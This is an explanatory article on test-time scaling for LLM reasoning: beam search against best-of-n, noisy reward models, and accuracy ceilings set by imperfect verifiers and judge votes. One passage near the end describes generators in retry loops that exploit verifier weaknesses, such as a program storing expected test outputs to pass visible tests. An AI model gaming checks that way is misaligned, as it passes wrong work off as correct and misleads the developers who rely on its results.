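Suppose a problem takes ten steps and half of all continuations are sound at each step. Only one complete answer in 1,024 is then sound, so best-of-n has to generate about 10,000 steps on average to find one. A beam of width 1 that tries eight continuations per step generates only 80, and 96% of the time it has at least one sound continuation at every step. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) generalizes this argument. It shows that the compute best-of-n needs can grow exponentially with the number of steps, while the compute for a filtered version of beam search grows only polynomially. This holds only if the reward model's errors are under control.

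Best-of-n is beam search with a single step, in which each candidate is a whole answer. With more steps, the search repeatedly picks the highest of many noisy scores, and the winner's curse applies each time. Beam search also can't recover a path it has dropped. In best-of-n, every new sample starts from the question and may turn out right, but once beam search has dropped the last sound path, more samples help only if the model happens to correct an error in a path that was kept.

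### One sound path among many rivals

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, analyze a single selection from n candidates, of which exactly one is sound. The true quality of the sound path is higher than that of its rivals by Δ, and the scorer adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. The sound path's score is a single draw, so on average it is not inflated, but the winner's curse inflates the best score among the n − 1 rivals by about σ√(2 log(n − 1)) when n is large. Setting this inflation equal to Δ gives the largest useful number of candidates:

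n̂ = 1 + exp( Δ² / (2σ²) ).

For example, suppose the sound path leads its rivals by 2 points and the noise is standard normal. The table shows how the sound path fares as the number of candidates grows. For comparison, the last column assumes that a quarter of the candidates are sound, however many there are.

| Candidates | Best rival's average score, above the rivals' mean | Chance that the winner is sound, one sound path | Chance that the winner is sound, a quarter sound |
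|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.85 | 82% | 82% |
| 16 | 1.74 | 59% | 94% |
| 28 | 2.00 | 50% | 96% |
| 100 | 2.50 | 32% | 99% |

With 27 rivals, the best one matches the sound path on average. The formula for n̂ gives only about 8 candidates, because √(2 log m) overstates the average maximum of m normal draws when m is small. For seven rivals, it gives 1.97 instead of 1.35. A more exact expression in the paper gives about 25 rivals.

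The two right-hand columns show why accuracy declines here, although independent sampling with normal errors never gets worse as the pool grows. In independent sampling, a larger pool contains proportionally more right answers, and the best of them benefits from inflated scores just as the best wrong answer does. In the model of Dalal and colleagues, every added candidate is wrong and competes with the right answer.

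Real searches probably lie between these cases. If the model rarely finds the key idea, most extra candidates are unsound. Many are also near-copies of each other. *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (2025) describes search trees that treat "3+4=7" and "4+3=7" as different steps. But if new continuations of a sound path are sound at a steady rate, a wider search finds more sound ones. Dalal and colleagues accept that several sound candidates would make selection easier, and describe their limit as a lower bound on the safe width.

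Exceeding n̂ also does not make search worse than no search. With 28 candidates and one sound path, selection finds the sound path half the time, while a random pick would find it 4% of the time. The formula gives the point where the best rival overtakes the sound path on average, but it does not compare search with a single unselected answer.

Beam search keeps k paths, so the sound path only has to rank among the top k. In the same example, a beam of width 2 that tries two continuations per path has four candidates and keeps the sound path 95% of the time. With width 4 and four continuations per path, it has 16 candidates and keeps the sound path 89% of the time. If each of ten steps offers a single sound path, the sound path survives all ten 61% of the time with width 2 and 30% of the time with width 4.

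### Perplexity against a trained step scorer

Dalal and colleagues tested beam widths from 1 to 4 on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, science, medicine and logic. The three reference models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. With a beam width of k, each of the k paths received k continuations at each step, so the scorer chose from k² candidates, or made no selection when k was 1.

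The experiment compared two scorers. One was perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model. The search favored paths with low perplexity under the model that wrote them. This scorer needs no training. The other, a process reward model from the Math-Shepherd project, estimates the probability that the latest step is correct. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Scorer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
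|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama | Perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Mistral | Perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen | Step scorer | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama | Step scorer | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral | Step scorer | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

With perplexity as the scorer, Llama and Mistral were most accurate without any selection, and Qwen's accuracy hardly changed. With the step scorer, all three models were most accurate at width 4, the widest setting, so the experiment did not find a width at which this scorer starts to reduce accuracy. Testing wider beams was impractical because a single run on one subject at width 4 took about a week on an A100 GPU.

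The declines under perplexity are less certain than they look. Llama's accuracy has a standard error of 1.3 points at width 1 and 3.4 at width 4, so the 5.4-point fall is about one and a half times its standard error. Comparing the two widths question by question might be more precise, since both used the same questions.

The results also do not test the formula. Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ or σ, which they say are not directly observable, and instead inferred a useful width of 1 for perplexity and at least 4 for the step scorer from the accuracy curves. A consistent preference for predictable text would also make accuracy fall as width increases, and the experiment cannot distinguish this bias from random noise. It does show that the same model and search procedure can gain or lose accuracy depending on the scorer.

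Mistral's accuracy on high-school biology fell from 63.0% at width 1 to 59.7% at width 4. In all 25 examined questions that the unselected answer got right and the beam got wrong, the beam's answer had the higher score. This is weak evidence of a defect, because a search that maximizes the score will usually find a higher-scoring answer whether or not that answer is right.

Dalal and colleagues' check of how close the decisions were is more useful. In 44% of 2,770 selections, the top two candidates' scores differed by less than 0.1, and in one case the wrong path won by 0.009. They suggest using such small margins as a warning sign that needs no answer key, though two sound paths can also score almost the same. They also recommend comparing widths 1 and 2 on a small set of questions before trying anything wider.

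Improving the scorer should help much more than widening the beam. In the formula, halving the noise in the example above raises n̂ from 8 candidates to nearly 3,000. They also propose, but have not tried, subtracting the expected inflation from the highest score. Subtracting the same amount from every candidate's score would not change the ranking, so this could help only in comparisons between pools of different sizes.

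### Width and depth in other experiments

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with repeated independent sampling on GSM8K and MATH. They used two 7-billion-parameter models and two kinds of scorer, a process reward model and an outcome value model, which estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to a right answer. In each comparison, both methods ended with the same number of complete solutions, which ranged from 1 to 32.

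With one solution, beam search guided by the process reward model beat repeated sampling by more than 20 percentage points on GSM8K. Repeated sampling had overtaken it by 16 solutions and led by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling led by nearly 30 points at 32 solutions. The table shows the lead of beam search over repeated sampling, in percentage points, on MATH problems of different difficulty with DeepSeekMath 7B.

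| Scorer | Complete solutions | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 3 | Level 5 (hardest) | Level 5, not in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome value model | 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| Outcome value model | 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| Process reward model | 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| Process reward model | 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

These figures measure coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of the final solutions is right. They do not show that the single answer returned by a wide beam is worse than the one returned by best-of-n. The paths in a beam share early steps, so they vary less than independent solutions, which lowers coverage even if the best path is good. Coverage matters most where a reliable check can pick out a right solution, as in formal theorem proving.

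In 77% to 89% of the failed searches that used the outcome value model, at some step the scorer discarded every sound partial solution available. The researchers counted a partial solution as sound if any of up to 16 completions of it was correct. Raising the number of candidates per step while keeping eight paths did not improve coverage and sometimes reduced it.

As a remedy, Yu, Li and Wang tried choosing paths at random, with higher-scoring paths more likely to be picked. On MATH, this raised the share of selections that kept a sound path by up to 6.1 percentage points, and on unfamiliar level 4 problems by up to 11.8. They measured only individual selections, not complete searches. Another approach is to split the beam into subtrees that do not compete with each other. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which this beat ordinary beam search on easy and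 medium problems at large compute budgets.

In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) measured the accuracy of the returned answer on 23 sets of mathematics problems. Best-of-8 reached 72.7%, and beam search with four paths reached 71.8% or 71.9%, depending on how it added up the scores. The difference was not significant, but beam search generated many more tokens. When the search kept only one path, raising the number of candidates per step from 6 to 20 changed accuracy from 71.6% to 71.2%. At least one of eight independent answers was right on 79.8% of problems, so the scorer sometimes failed to pick a right answer that was available.

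The study found a likely reason in the scores of unfinished solutions. Near the end of a solution, the correlation between score and correctness was about 0.5, but ten steps earlier it was about 0.37. Beam search relies on these early scores, while best-of-n can judge an answer by its final score alone. The study used only one language model and the scorer trained for it.

With a better scorer, the same extra breadth can improve accuracy. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) kept four paths and varied the number of continuations per path. Their own scorer estimates the chance that each step breaks a valid solution and the chance that it repairs an invalid one. The table gives accuracy in percent on 500 MATH problems, with Qwen3-1.7B as the reference model.

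| Scorer | 16 candidates per step | 32 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-and-repair scorer, 4B | 76.0 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | 74.8 | 74.0 | 75.8 |
| Standard process reward model, 4B | 62.3 | 59.8 | 61.4 |
| Step and final-answer labels combined, 1.7B | 67.4 | 64.6 | 64.0 |

Most of the changes along the rows are small, given that a single accuracy figure on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2 points. The differences between rows are much larger. Elsewhere in the paper, single answers from the same reference model are right 65.8% of the time on these problems, a higher accuracy than beam search with the standard 4B scorer reaches at any breadth. The sampling settings may have differed, but if they were the same, beam search with that scorer did worse than no search.

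The scorer is not always the cause. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) used a fine-tuned Llama2-7B with a search method modeled on the game-playing program AlphaZero. The method grows a tree of partial solutions over many simulations, returns repeatedly to promising branches, and tends to choose the branch it visited most. The researchers increased the width, depth and number of simulations together.

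| Accuracy | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, original rule | 56.0% | 56.7% | 53.6% |
| GSM8K, new rule | 55.1% | 57.9% | 58.4% |
| Game24, original rule | 74.4% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Game24, new rule | 71.6% | 83.4% | 85.3% |

At the large budget on GSM8K, the original search wrote about 17,000 tokens per problem and did no better than best-of-32, which wrote 3,500. The researchers traced this to the search giving most of its visits to a few branches. Their new rule divides the simulations equally among the candidate branches, drops the worse half and repeats until one remains. Both rules used the same value model, so better use of its scores was enough to restore the gain on GSM8K. On Game24, which asks for a calculation that turns four numbers into 24, the drop under the original rule was about as large as the variation between settings.

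Beam search can fail even with a perfect scorer. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs an example in which partial answers are scored exactly, but beam search discards a whole branch by the halfway point and does much worse than a suitable form of random sampling. For a 40-step answer, this happens at every width up to 2¹⁹ (about 524,000).

### Predicting which partial answer will score highest

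Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, allocate samples among partial answers by predicting the best score each could lead to. They observed that the highest scores for a partial answer's completions closely follow the upper tail of a normal distribution, even when the other scores are not normally distributed. To predict the best score among N completions, they sample a few dozen, take the mean and variance of the top tenth of the scores, and calculate which normal distribution has a top tenth with that mean and variance. For example, if the top tenth has a mean of 5.0 and a variance of 0.17, that distribution has a mean of 3.2 and a standard deviation of 1.0. The expected maximum of 1,000 standard normal draws is 3.24, so the predicted best score for 1,000 completions is about 6.5.

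The search then has two rounds:

1. Write several openings of 100 tokens, complete each one m times and predict its best score.
2. Spend the rest of the budget on the opening with the highest prediction, and return the highest-scoring answer from either round.

With N = 1,000, their schedule gives roughly 7 openings and 66 completions of each. Each prediction therefore depends on about seven scores.

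The paper tests the method on three sets of competition problems, with budgets of up to 1,000 answers. On the AIME 2024 problems, the scores of the winning answers from a 1-billion-parameter model totaled 120.2, compared with 92.9 for best-of-1,000. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the totals were 256.0 and 247.1, though the paper elsewhere gives 337.9 for best-of-1,000 with the same model and problems.

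All of these totals come from the reward model that did the selecting. AIME problems have known answers, but the main results do not include the share of problems solved. A higher total shows that the search finds higher-scoring answers, which also happens during overoptimization. If the reward model overrates a certain kind of opening, the method will use half its budget on openings of that kind.

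Li and colleagues prove that, when all scores are normal and N is large enough, their search with N samples scores at least as high as best-of-n with a larger budget of N^(1+γ) samples. If openings and completions contribute equally to the variation in scores, γ is 0.125, and 1,000 samples would match about 2,400. If true reward peaks at a few hundred samples, the search could go further past the peak than best-of-n for the same compute. They leave reward model errors to future work.

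## The accuracy ceiling set by imperfect verifiers

Best-of-n and beam search need a score that ranks candidates. For code and formal proofs, a developer can often use a simpler check that only accepts or rejects an answer, such as unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. The system can then draw answers one at a time and return the first that passes. Drawing more answers doesn't make this selection stricter, so the method seems safer than returning the highest-scoring answer. But most checks accept some wrong answers, which limits accuracy however many answers the system draws.

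### Coverage and accuracy

Coverage, the measure used in the beam-search experiments, counts a problem as solved if at least one sample is correct, while accuracy counts it only if the returned answer is correct. Coverage and accuracy are equal only if the selection method reliably picks a correct sample when there is one. Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, warns that many studies report coverage even though a user receives only one answer.

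Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured coverage with up to 10,000 samples per problem and found that it kept rising.

| Task | Model | One sample | Many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Pythia-160M | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 samples) |
| CodeContests (competitive programming) | Gemma-2B | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 samples) |
| SWE-bench Lite (bug reports and requests from real software projects) | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% | 56% (250 samples) |

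The best published system at the time solved 43% of SWE-bench Lite with a single attempt per issue. Sampling a weaker model several times could also cost less than using a stronger model once. With the same agent software, five attempts by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for about $11 in total, while one attempt by GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39. These results raised the hope that a weak, cheap model could match a strong one if it made enough attempts.

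For most models and tasks, the formula coverage ≈ exp(a·nᵇ), with fitted constants a and b, described the coverage curves well. (Both constants are negative, since coverage rises toward 100%.) *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, a 2025 paper, explains why coverage rises so slowly. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially. The average of this chance over many problems falls much more slowly because a few problems are extremely hard for the model.

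*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that, in the same collection of samples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them at least once. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Most later attempts therefore go to problems on which the model is nearly always wrong.

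MATH has no automatic check that works without the answer key. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues chose the final answer by majority vote, by reward model, and by a vote weighted by reward, and the largest improvement in accuracy over that range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Voting cannot find a right answer that turns up once in a thousand samples, because a more common wrong answer outvotes it.

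### The ceiling on accuracy

An automatic check avoids this problem only if it never accepts a wrong answer. Suppose that a model's answer to a certain problem is right with probability p, and that the verifier accepts every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones. Each attempt then has one of three results:

- The answer is right and the verifier accepts it, with probability p.
- The answer is wrong and the verifier accepts it, with probability f(1 − p).
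- The verifier rejects the answer, and the system tries again under the same conditions.

A rejection changes nothing about the next attempt, so the answer that the verifier finally accepts is right with probability

p / (p + f(1 − p)).

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula, so more compute cannot raise the ceiling.

| Chance p that one answer is right | f = 1% | f = 5% | f = 20% |
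|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 95% | 83% |
| 10% | 92% | 69% | 36% |
| 1% | 50% | 17% | 5% |

A verifier's false-positive rate of 5% hardly matters on a problem that the model solves half the time. If the model solves the problem once in a hundred attempts, about five wrong answers pass for every right one. Repeated sampling can help most on problems the model rarely solves, but the verifier's mistakes also reduce accuracy most on those problems.

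If the system gives up after n attempts, its accuracy is the ceiling multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, where s = p + f(1 − p) is the chance that the verifier accepts a given attempt. Iyengar proves a general version of this formula, which also holds if the system draws all n answers and picks at random among the accepted ones. For p = 1% and f = 5%, coverage and accuracy compare as follows:

| Attempts | Coverage | Accuracy |
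|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 16.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 16.8% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 16.8% |

With few samples, accuracy is close to coverage, so the verifier seems almost perfect. An experiment that stops at ten samples would show little sign of the gap between accuracy and coverage at 100 samples.

The formula applies to one problem at a time and gives misleading results for an average success rate. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem in one half of a set and no chance of solving the others. Its average success rate is 25%, for which the formula gives a ceiling of 87% at f = 5%. The true ceiling is 48%, because it is 95% on the first half and zero on the second.

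Errors also accumulate when a task has several steps and the system retries each step until a verifier accepts it. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) works out this case. If each attempt has a 50% chance of being correct (p) and the verifier accepts 5% of wrong attempts (f), each step takes fewer than two attempts on average, and the accepted result is wrong 4.8% of the time. Over ten such steps, the chance of at least one accepted error is 39%.

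### Verifiers that reject right answers

Real verifiers also reject some right answers. If the verifier accepts a right answer with probability τ, the ceiling becomes

τp / (τp + f(1 − p)).

The odds that an accepted answer is right are then p/(1 − p) multiplied by τ/f, so the verifier affects the ceiling only through the ratio τ/f. A verifier that accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones has a ratio of 20. A stricter verifier that accepts only half of the right answers but just 1% of the wrong ones has a ratio of 50. At p = 10%, the stricter verifier raises the ceiling from 69% to 85%, but getting an accepted answer takes 17 attempts on average instead of 7.

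A strict acceptance threshold can lower accuracy when the sampling budget is small. Iyengar examined a language model that judged proposed code changes on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-screened software issues. When the system had only one attempt per issue, submitting only changes that the judge rated above 0.5 lowered the share of solved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct changes.

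Brown and colleagues found false rejections in standard benchmarks too. Of the 122 CodeContests problems with reference solutions in Python, 35 had solutions labeled correct that failed the tests. Some tests accepted only one output where the problem allowed several, and others used inputs that the problem statement ruled out. On SWE-bench Lite, 34 of 300 issues had flaky tests, which can pass a program on one run and fail it on another. Brown and colleagues ran these tests 11 times and took the majority result. Flaky tests also raise the false-positive rate if a system reruns them until a wrong program passes.

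Iyengar's formula also shows that, for a single problem, the share of returned answers that are right does not depend on n, whether or not the verifier rejects some right answers. With more attempts, fewer cases end without an answer, and the added answers are right and wrong in a fixed proportion.

### Short programs and stricter tests

The formula does not reveal how large f is in practice, or whether it differs between models. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises. Each has an extended version, HumanEval+ or MBPP+, with many more tests per exercise. The original tests served as the verifier and the extended ones as the true standard:

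1. Models from the GPT, Llama, Command and other families wrote at least 200 programs per exercise for HumanEval and 50 for MBPP.
2. The researchers kept the programs that passed the original tests.
3. They ran these programs on the extended tests and counted any that failed as false positives.
4. For each model, they averaged over exercises the share of kept programs that passed the extended tests. This is the accuracy that the model would reach with unlimited attempts.

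The researchers excluded exercises whose tests looked faulty. For example, they dropped 28 MBPP exercises on which every program from every model that passed the original tests failed the extended ones. The exclusions left 150 HumanEval and 321 MBPP exercises. The ceiling can't be measured on exercises where none of a model's programs passed, so the researchers also calculated results with the ceiling on these exercises set to 0 and then to 1. The two results were far apart for the weakest models.

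The researchers also read ten randomly chosen false positives. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also rounded them down, which the original tests missed because they used only integers. Others failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs. A few were debatable, such as one that raised an error for an empty list where the extended tests expected an empty result, because the exercise was unclear about which was right.

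### Weaker models against stronger ones

Among programs that passed the original tests, those written by weaker models were more often wrong than those written by stronger models. The relationship between a model's single-answer accuracy and its ceiling was nearly linear on both benchmarks. It was strongest on exercises with poor tests, which made up a large minority of each benchmark.

A single answer from a strong model can therefore beat unlimited attempts by a weak one. This happens whenever the strong model's accuracy on one attempt is higher than the weak model's accuracy among programs that passed the tests. Stroebl and colleagues found that several models were less accurate among passing programs than GPT-4o was on one attempt, so those cheap models could not catch up on these exercises by sampling more.

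Stroebl and colleagues define the false-positive rate as the share of accepted programs that are wrong. In the ceiling formula, f is the share of wrong programs that the verifier accepts, which moves in the opposite direction as models become more accurate. Iyengar measured f for 17 models on HumanEval+ and found that it rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o and was almost perfectly correlated with accuracy. He presents this as a replication of the earlier result, although the two quantities are different.

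Both findings can be true. If, hypothetically, the weak model writes correct programs 10% of the time and the strong one 90% of the time, then with Iyengar's false-positive rates, 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. The strong model makes far fewer mistakes, but its mistakes are probably subtler and more likely to get past the tests. A false-positive rate measured on one model therefore shouldn't be used for another.

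The same ceiling applies when developers build training data by sampling until a verifier accepts an answer. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the formula for that case and shows that, at a fixed f, a weaker model produces a larger share of mislabeled examples. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that this limits how good a reasoning model can become when trained on data from a weak model, but they did not test it.

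The size of the problem on larger software projects is less certain. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, checked code changes that three tools had written and that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers edited when they fixed the issue. When Wang and colleagues ran all the developers' tests, 7.8% of the accepted changes failed. They then had a language model write tests to expose differences from the human fix, and inspected a sample of the changes that behaved differently. From this they estimate that about 11% of the accepted changes were wrong and that reported success rates were about six percentage points too high.

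For each issue, these tools submitted at most one change that passed the tests. When a system makes 250 attempts, as in the experiment by Brown and colleagues, the later successes come from issues that the model rarely solves, where the ceiling is lowest. On SWE-bench Lite, the experiment used the same tests to accept and grade changes, so 56% is the share of issues with at least one change that passed those tests. The share actually solved is probably lower.

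### Code quality

Stroebl and colleagues also tested whether false positives are worse in ways that tests don't measure. In separate prompts, they asked the models to:

- use one naming style, such as camelCase or snake_case;
- keep lines under 70 characters and functions under 30 lines;
- comment every line.

For every model and every readability instruction, programs that passed only the original tests followed the instruction less often than programs that also passed the extended tests. A developer who resamples until the tests pass may therefore also get less readable code. The researchers suspect the same is true of simplicity and modularity, which are harder to measure automatically.

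Gui and colleagues found that wrong programs with high reward-model scores looked tidier than other wrong programs. The two results are compatible because a reward model scores the code itself and can reward tidiness, while unit tests check only what the program does. A human reviewer may therefore find it easier to spot a bad program that passed the tests than one that a reward model selected, though neither study tested this.

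### The best number of attempts

When a wrong answer is worse than no answer, the best number of attempts can be small even if computation is free. For example, a wrong program that passes its tests can end up in a product, whereas a user who receives no program at least knows that the problem is unsolved. If a wrong answer is no worse than no answer, further attempts can only help.

Suppose a model has a 0.5 probability of solving a task on each attempt for half of all tasks, and can never solve the other half. The verifier accepts all right answers and 5% of wrong ones. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1, and no answer scores 0.

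| Attempts allowed per task | Right answers | Wrong answers | Average net gain per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 3.8% | 21.3 |
| 2 | 36.9% | 6.7% | 30.2 |
| 3 | 42.5% | 9.3% | 33.3 |
| 4 | 45.2% | 11.5% | 33.7 |
| 5 | 46.5% | 13.6% | 32.8 |
| 20 | 47.6% | 34.5% | 13.2 |
| 50 | 47.6% | 48.5% | −0.9 |

The fourth attempt is still worth making because it returns a right answer on 2.7% of all tasks and a wrong one on 2.3%. The fifth does more harm than good, returning a right answer on 1.3% of tasks and a wrong one on 2.1%. With 50 attempts per task, the developer would have done better to return no answers.

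The later attempts lower the expected score because each rejection makes it more likely that the task is unsolvable. The verifier rejects an attempt on a solvable task 47.5% of the time and an attempt on an unsolvable task 95% of the time, so each rejection doubles the odds that the task is unsolvable. These odds start at 1 to 1 and reach 8 to 1 after three rejections and 16 to 1 after four. One more attempt gains 0.475 points on average if the task is solvable and loses 0.05 if it is not, so it raises the expected score as long as the odds are below 9.5 to 1.

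The best number of attempts depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses twice as much as a right one gains, the best number is three, and if it loses eight times as much, the system should not attempt the task. A better verifier, with f lowered from 5% to 1%, raises the best number only from four to six, but it raises the net gain at that number from 34 to 45 points per 100 tasks.

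The best number of attempts is finite only because tasks differ in their success rates. If every task had the same success rate, a rejection would not change the next attempt's chance of success, so either every attempt would be worth making or none would. Attempts must also cost enough to lose money on the hardest tasks.

Stroebl and colleagues observed the same effect on HumanEval. For each model, they took 200 programs per exercise, put them in random order and returned the first to pass the original tests within K attempts. A right program gained one point and a wrong one lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. They averaged the results over 1,000 random orders. When a wrong program lost four points, the best K was at most 5 for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. With larger penalties, the best K was sometimes zero.

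One mathematical model divides programming exercises into easy and hard, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. The language model is right 87% of the time on easy exercises, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of the time on hard ones. The verifier accepts 25% of wrong programs. Unlimited attempts would therefore raise accuracy from 56% to 72%. The best limit on the number of attempts, K, depends on the penalty for returning a wrong program. It is 3 if the penalty is 0.7 times the reward for a right program, 2 if the two are equal, and 1 if the penalty is twice the reward. If the penalty is below about 0.6 times the reward, even attempts on hard exercises raise the expected score, so the best K is no longer finite.

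Some models had a higher limit. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose steeply with K, but for the Code Llama and Command models it rose only gradually, so their best K was much higher when a wrong program was assumed to do little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also have no evidence of how much harm a wrong program does in real use. People wrote their tests, but a deployed system would often have to rely on tests written by a language model, which may reject more correct programs.

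### A plateau instead of a decline

The falling curves in Stroebl and colleagues' paper plot net reward, which includes a cost for wrong answers. Accuracy does not fall in their setting, where the system stops at the first accepted answer and attempts are independent. They also distinguish the accuracy ceiling from the decline that Gao and colleagues measured with reward models.

A verifier that only accepts or rejects gives all accepted answers the same score, so the calibration curve Q is flat across the top of the ranking, and accuracy V(n) levels off at the height of that flat section. Accuracy could decline only if the verifier accepted wrong answers more readily than right ones. If the verifier gives a graded score and the system returns the highest-scoring answer, each additional sample moves the winner further up the ranking, where Q may fall, as it did for the learned verifier of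 Cobbe and colleagues.

Returning the highest-scoring answer is sometimes better all the same. Iyengar compared it with a random choice among answers that a language-model judge had accepted. The highest score, which combined the opinions of many weak verifiers, reached 86% to 93% on 500 MATH problems, while selection by judges reached about 81%. On GPQA, the highest score reached only about 43%, and a single call to a judge gave 46% to 49%. The result depends on whether the answers with the very highest scores are more often right than the average accepted answer. (Whether to spend compute on more checks instead is a separate question.)

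The plateau also depends on the attempts being independent. Many coding systems show the model which tests failed and ask it to try again. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) warns that a generator can then find answers that exploit the verifier's weaknesses, even if the verifier is reliable on isolated answers. For example, a program can pass all the visible tests by storing their expected outputs. If such answers become more common with each round, the false-positive rate also rises, and a ceiling estimated from independent samples will be too high.

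## Choosing between more samples and more checks

More attempts cannot raise accuracy above the limit set by the verifier, so a developer might instead use the compute to check each answer more times. Whether this helps depends mostly on whether the extra checks repeat the first check's mistakes.

### What a second check adds

If a model is right 10% of the time and its verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, drawing more samples cannot raise accuracy above 69%. Suppose the developer adds a second check with the same error rates and returns only answers that pass both. If the two checks err independently, a wrong answer passes both with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and the limit rises to about 98%. If the second check accepts exactly the same wrong answers, as when a developer runs the same tests twice, the limit stays at 69%.

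Most pairs of checks are partly correlated. If each check has false-positive rate f and their verdicts on wrong answers have correlation ρ, a wrong answer passes both with probability f² + ρf(1 − f).

| Correlation ρ | Wrong answers that pass both checks | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 98% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 87% |
| 0.6 | 3.1% | 78% |
| 1 | 5% | 69% |

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) models a series of checks that must all accept an answer. Each wrong answer has its own probability of passing a check. The wrong answers that survive the first few checks are mostly those with a high probability of passing, so each further check catches a smaller share of them. In Han's example, half of all answers are right, one check accepts 30% of wrong answers on average, and the correlation between checks is 0.3.

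| Checks | Accuracy if the checks were independent | Accuracy with correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

Some wrong answers may pass every check. If 1% of wrong answers do, adding checks cannot raise the ceiling in the first example above 92%.

Repeated checks can do harm if they sometimes reject right answers. Han constructs a case in which one check accepts 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, yet after many checks almost all the answers that remain are wrong. This is because answers that nearly always pass are more common among the wrong ones than the right ones. His data are all synthetic, so they do not show how often real verifiers behave this way. But a developer can estimate the correlation between repeated checks by running the verifier twice on each of a set of known wrong answers.

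### Why more judges can accept more wrong answers

Instead of requiring every check to accept, developers often ask several language-model judges and follow the majority. This makes things worse for a wrong answer that convinces most judges. If each of three judges accepts such an answer with probability 0.6, the majority accepts it with probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

With nine judges, the probability is 0.733. This can happen without the judges copying one another, as long as the answer appeals to a weakness that most of them have.

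A majority vote also accepts more right answers, so a higher false-positive rate alone does not lower the ceiling. Iyengar proves that extra judges lower the ceiling exactly when they increase the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a larger factor than the rate for right answers. In the next table, half of the answers are right, and each judge accepts a wrong answer with probability 0.6.

| Chance that a judge accepts a right answer | Ceiling with one judge | Ceiling with a majority of three |
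|---|---|---|
| 80% | 57.1% | 58.0% |
| 90% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 95% | 61.3% | 60.5% |

When judges already accept nearly all right answers, a vote can add few more of them.

Iyengar tested this on real judges, using public verdicts by eight language models on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each call went to a randomly chosen judge, and the majority verdict determined whether an answer was accepted. On MATH-500, using nine calls instead of one raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4% and the share of right answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%. In relative terms, the increase was larger for wrong answers. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

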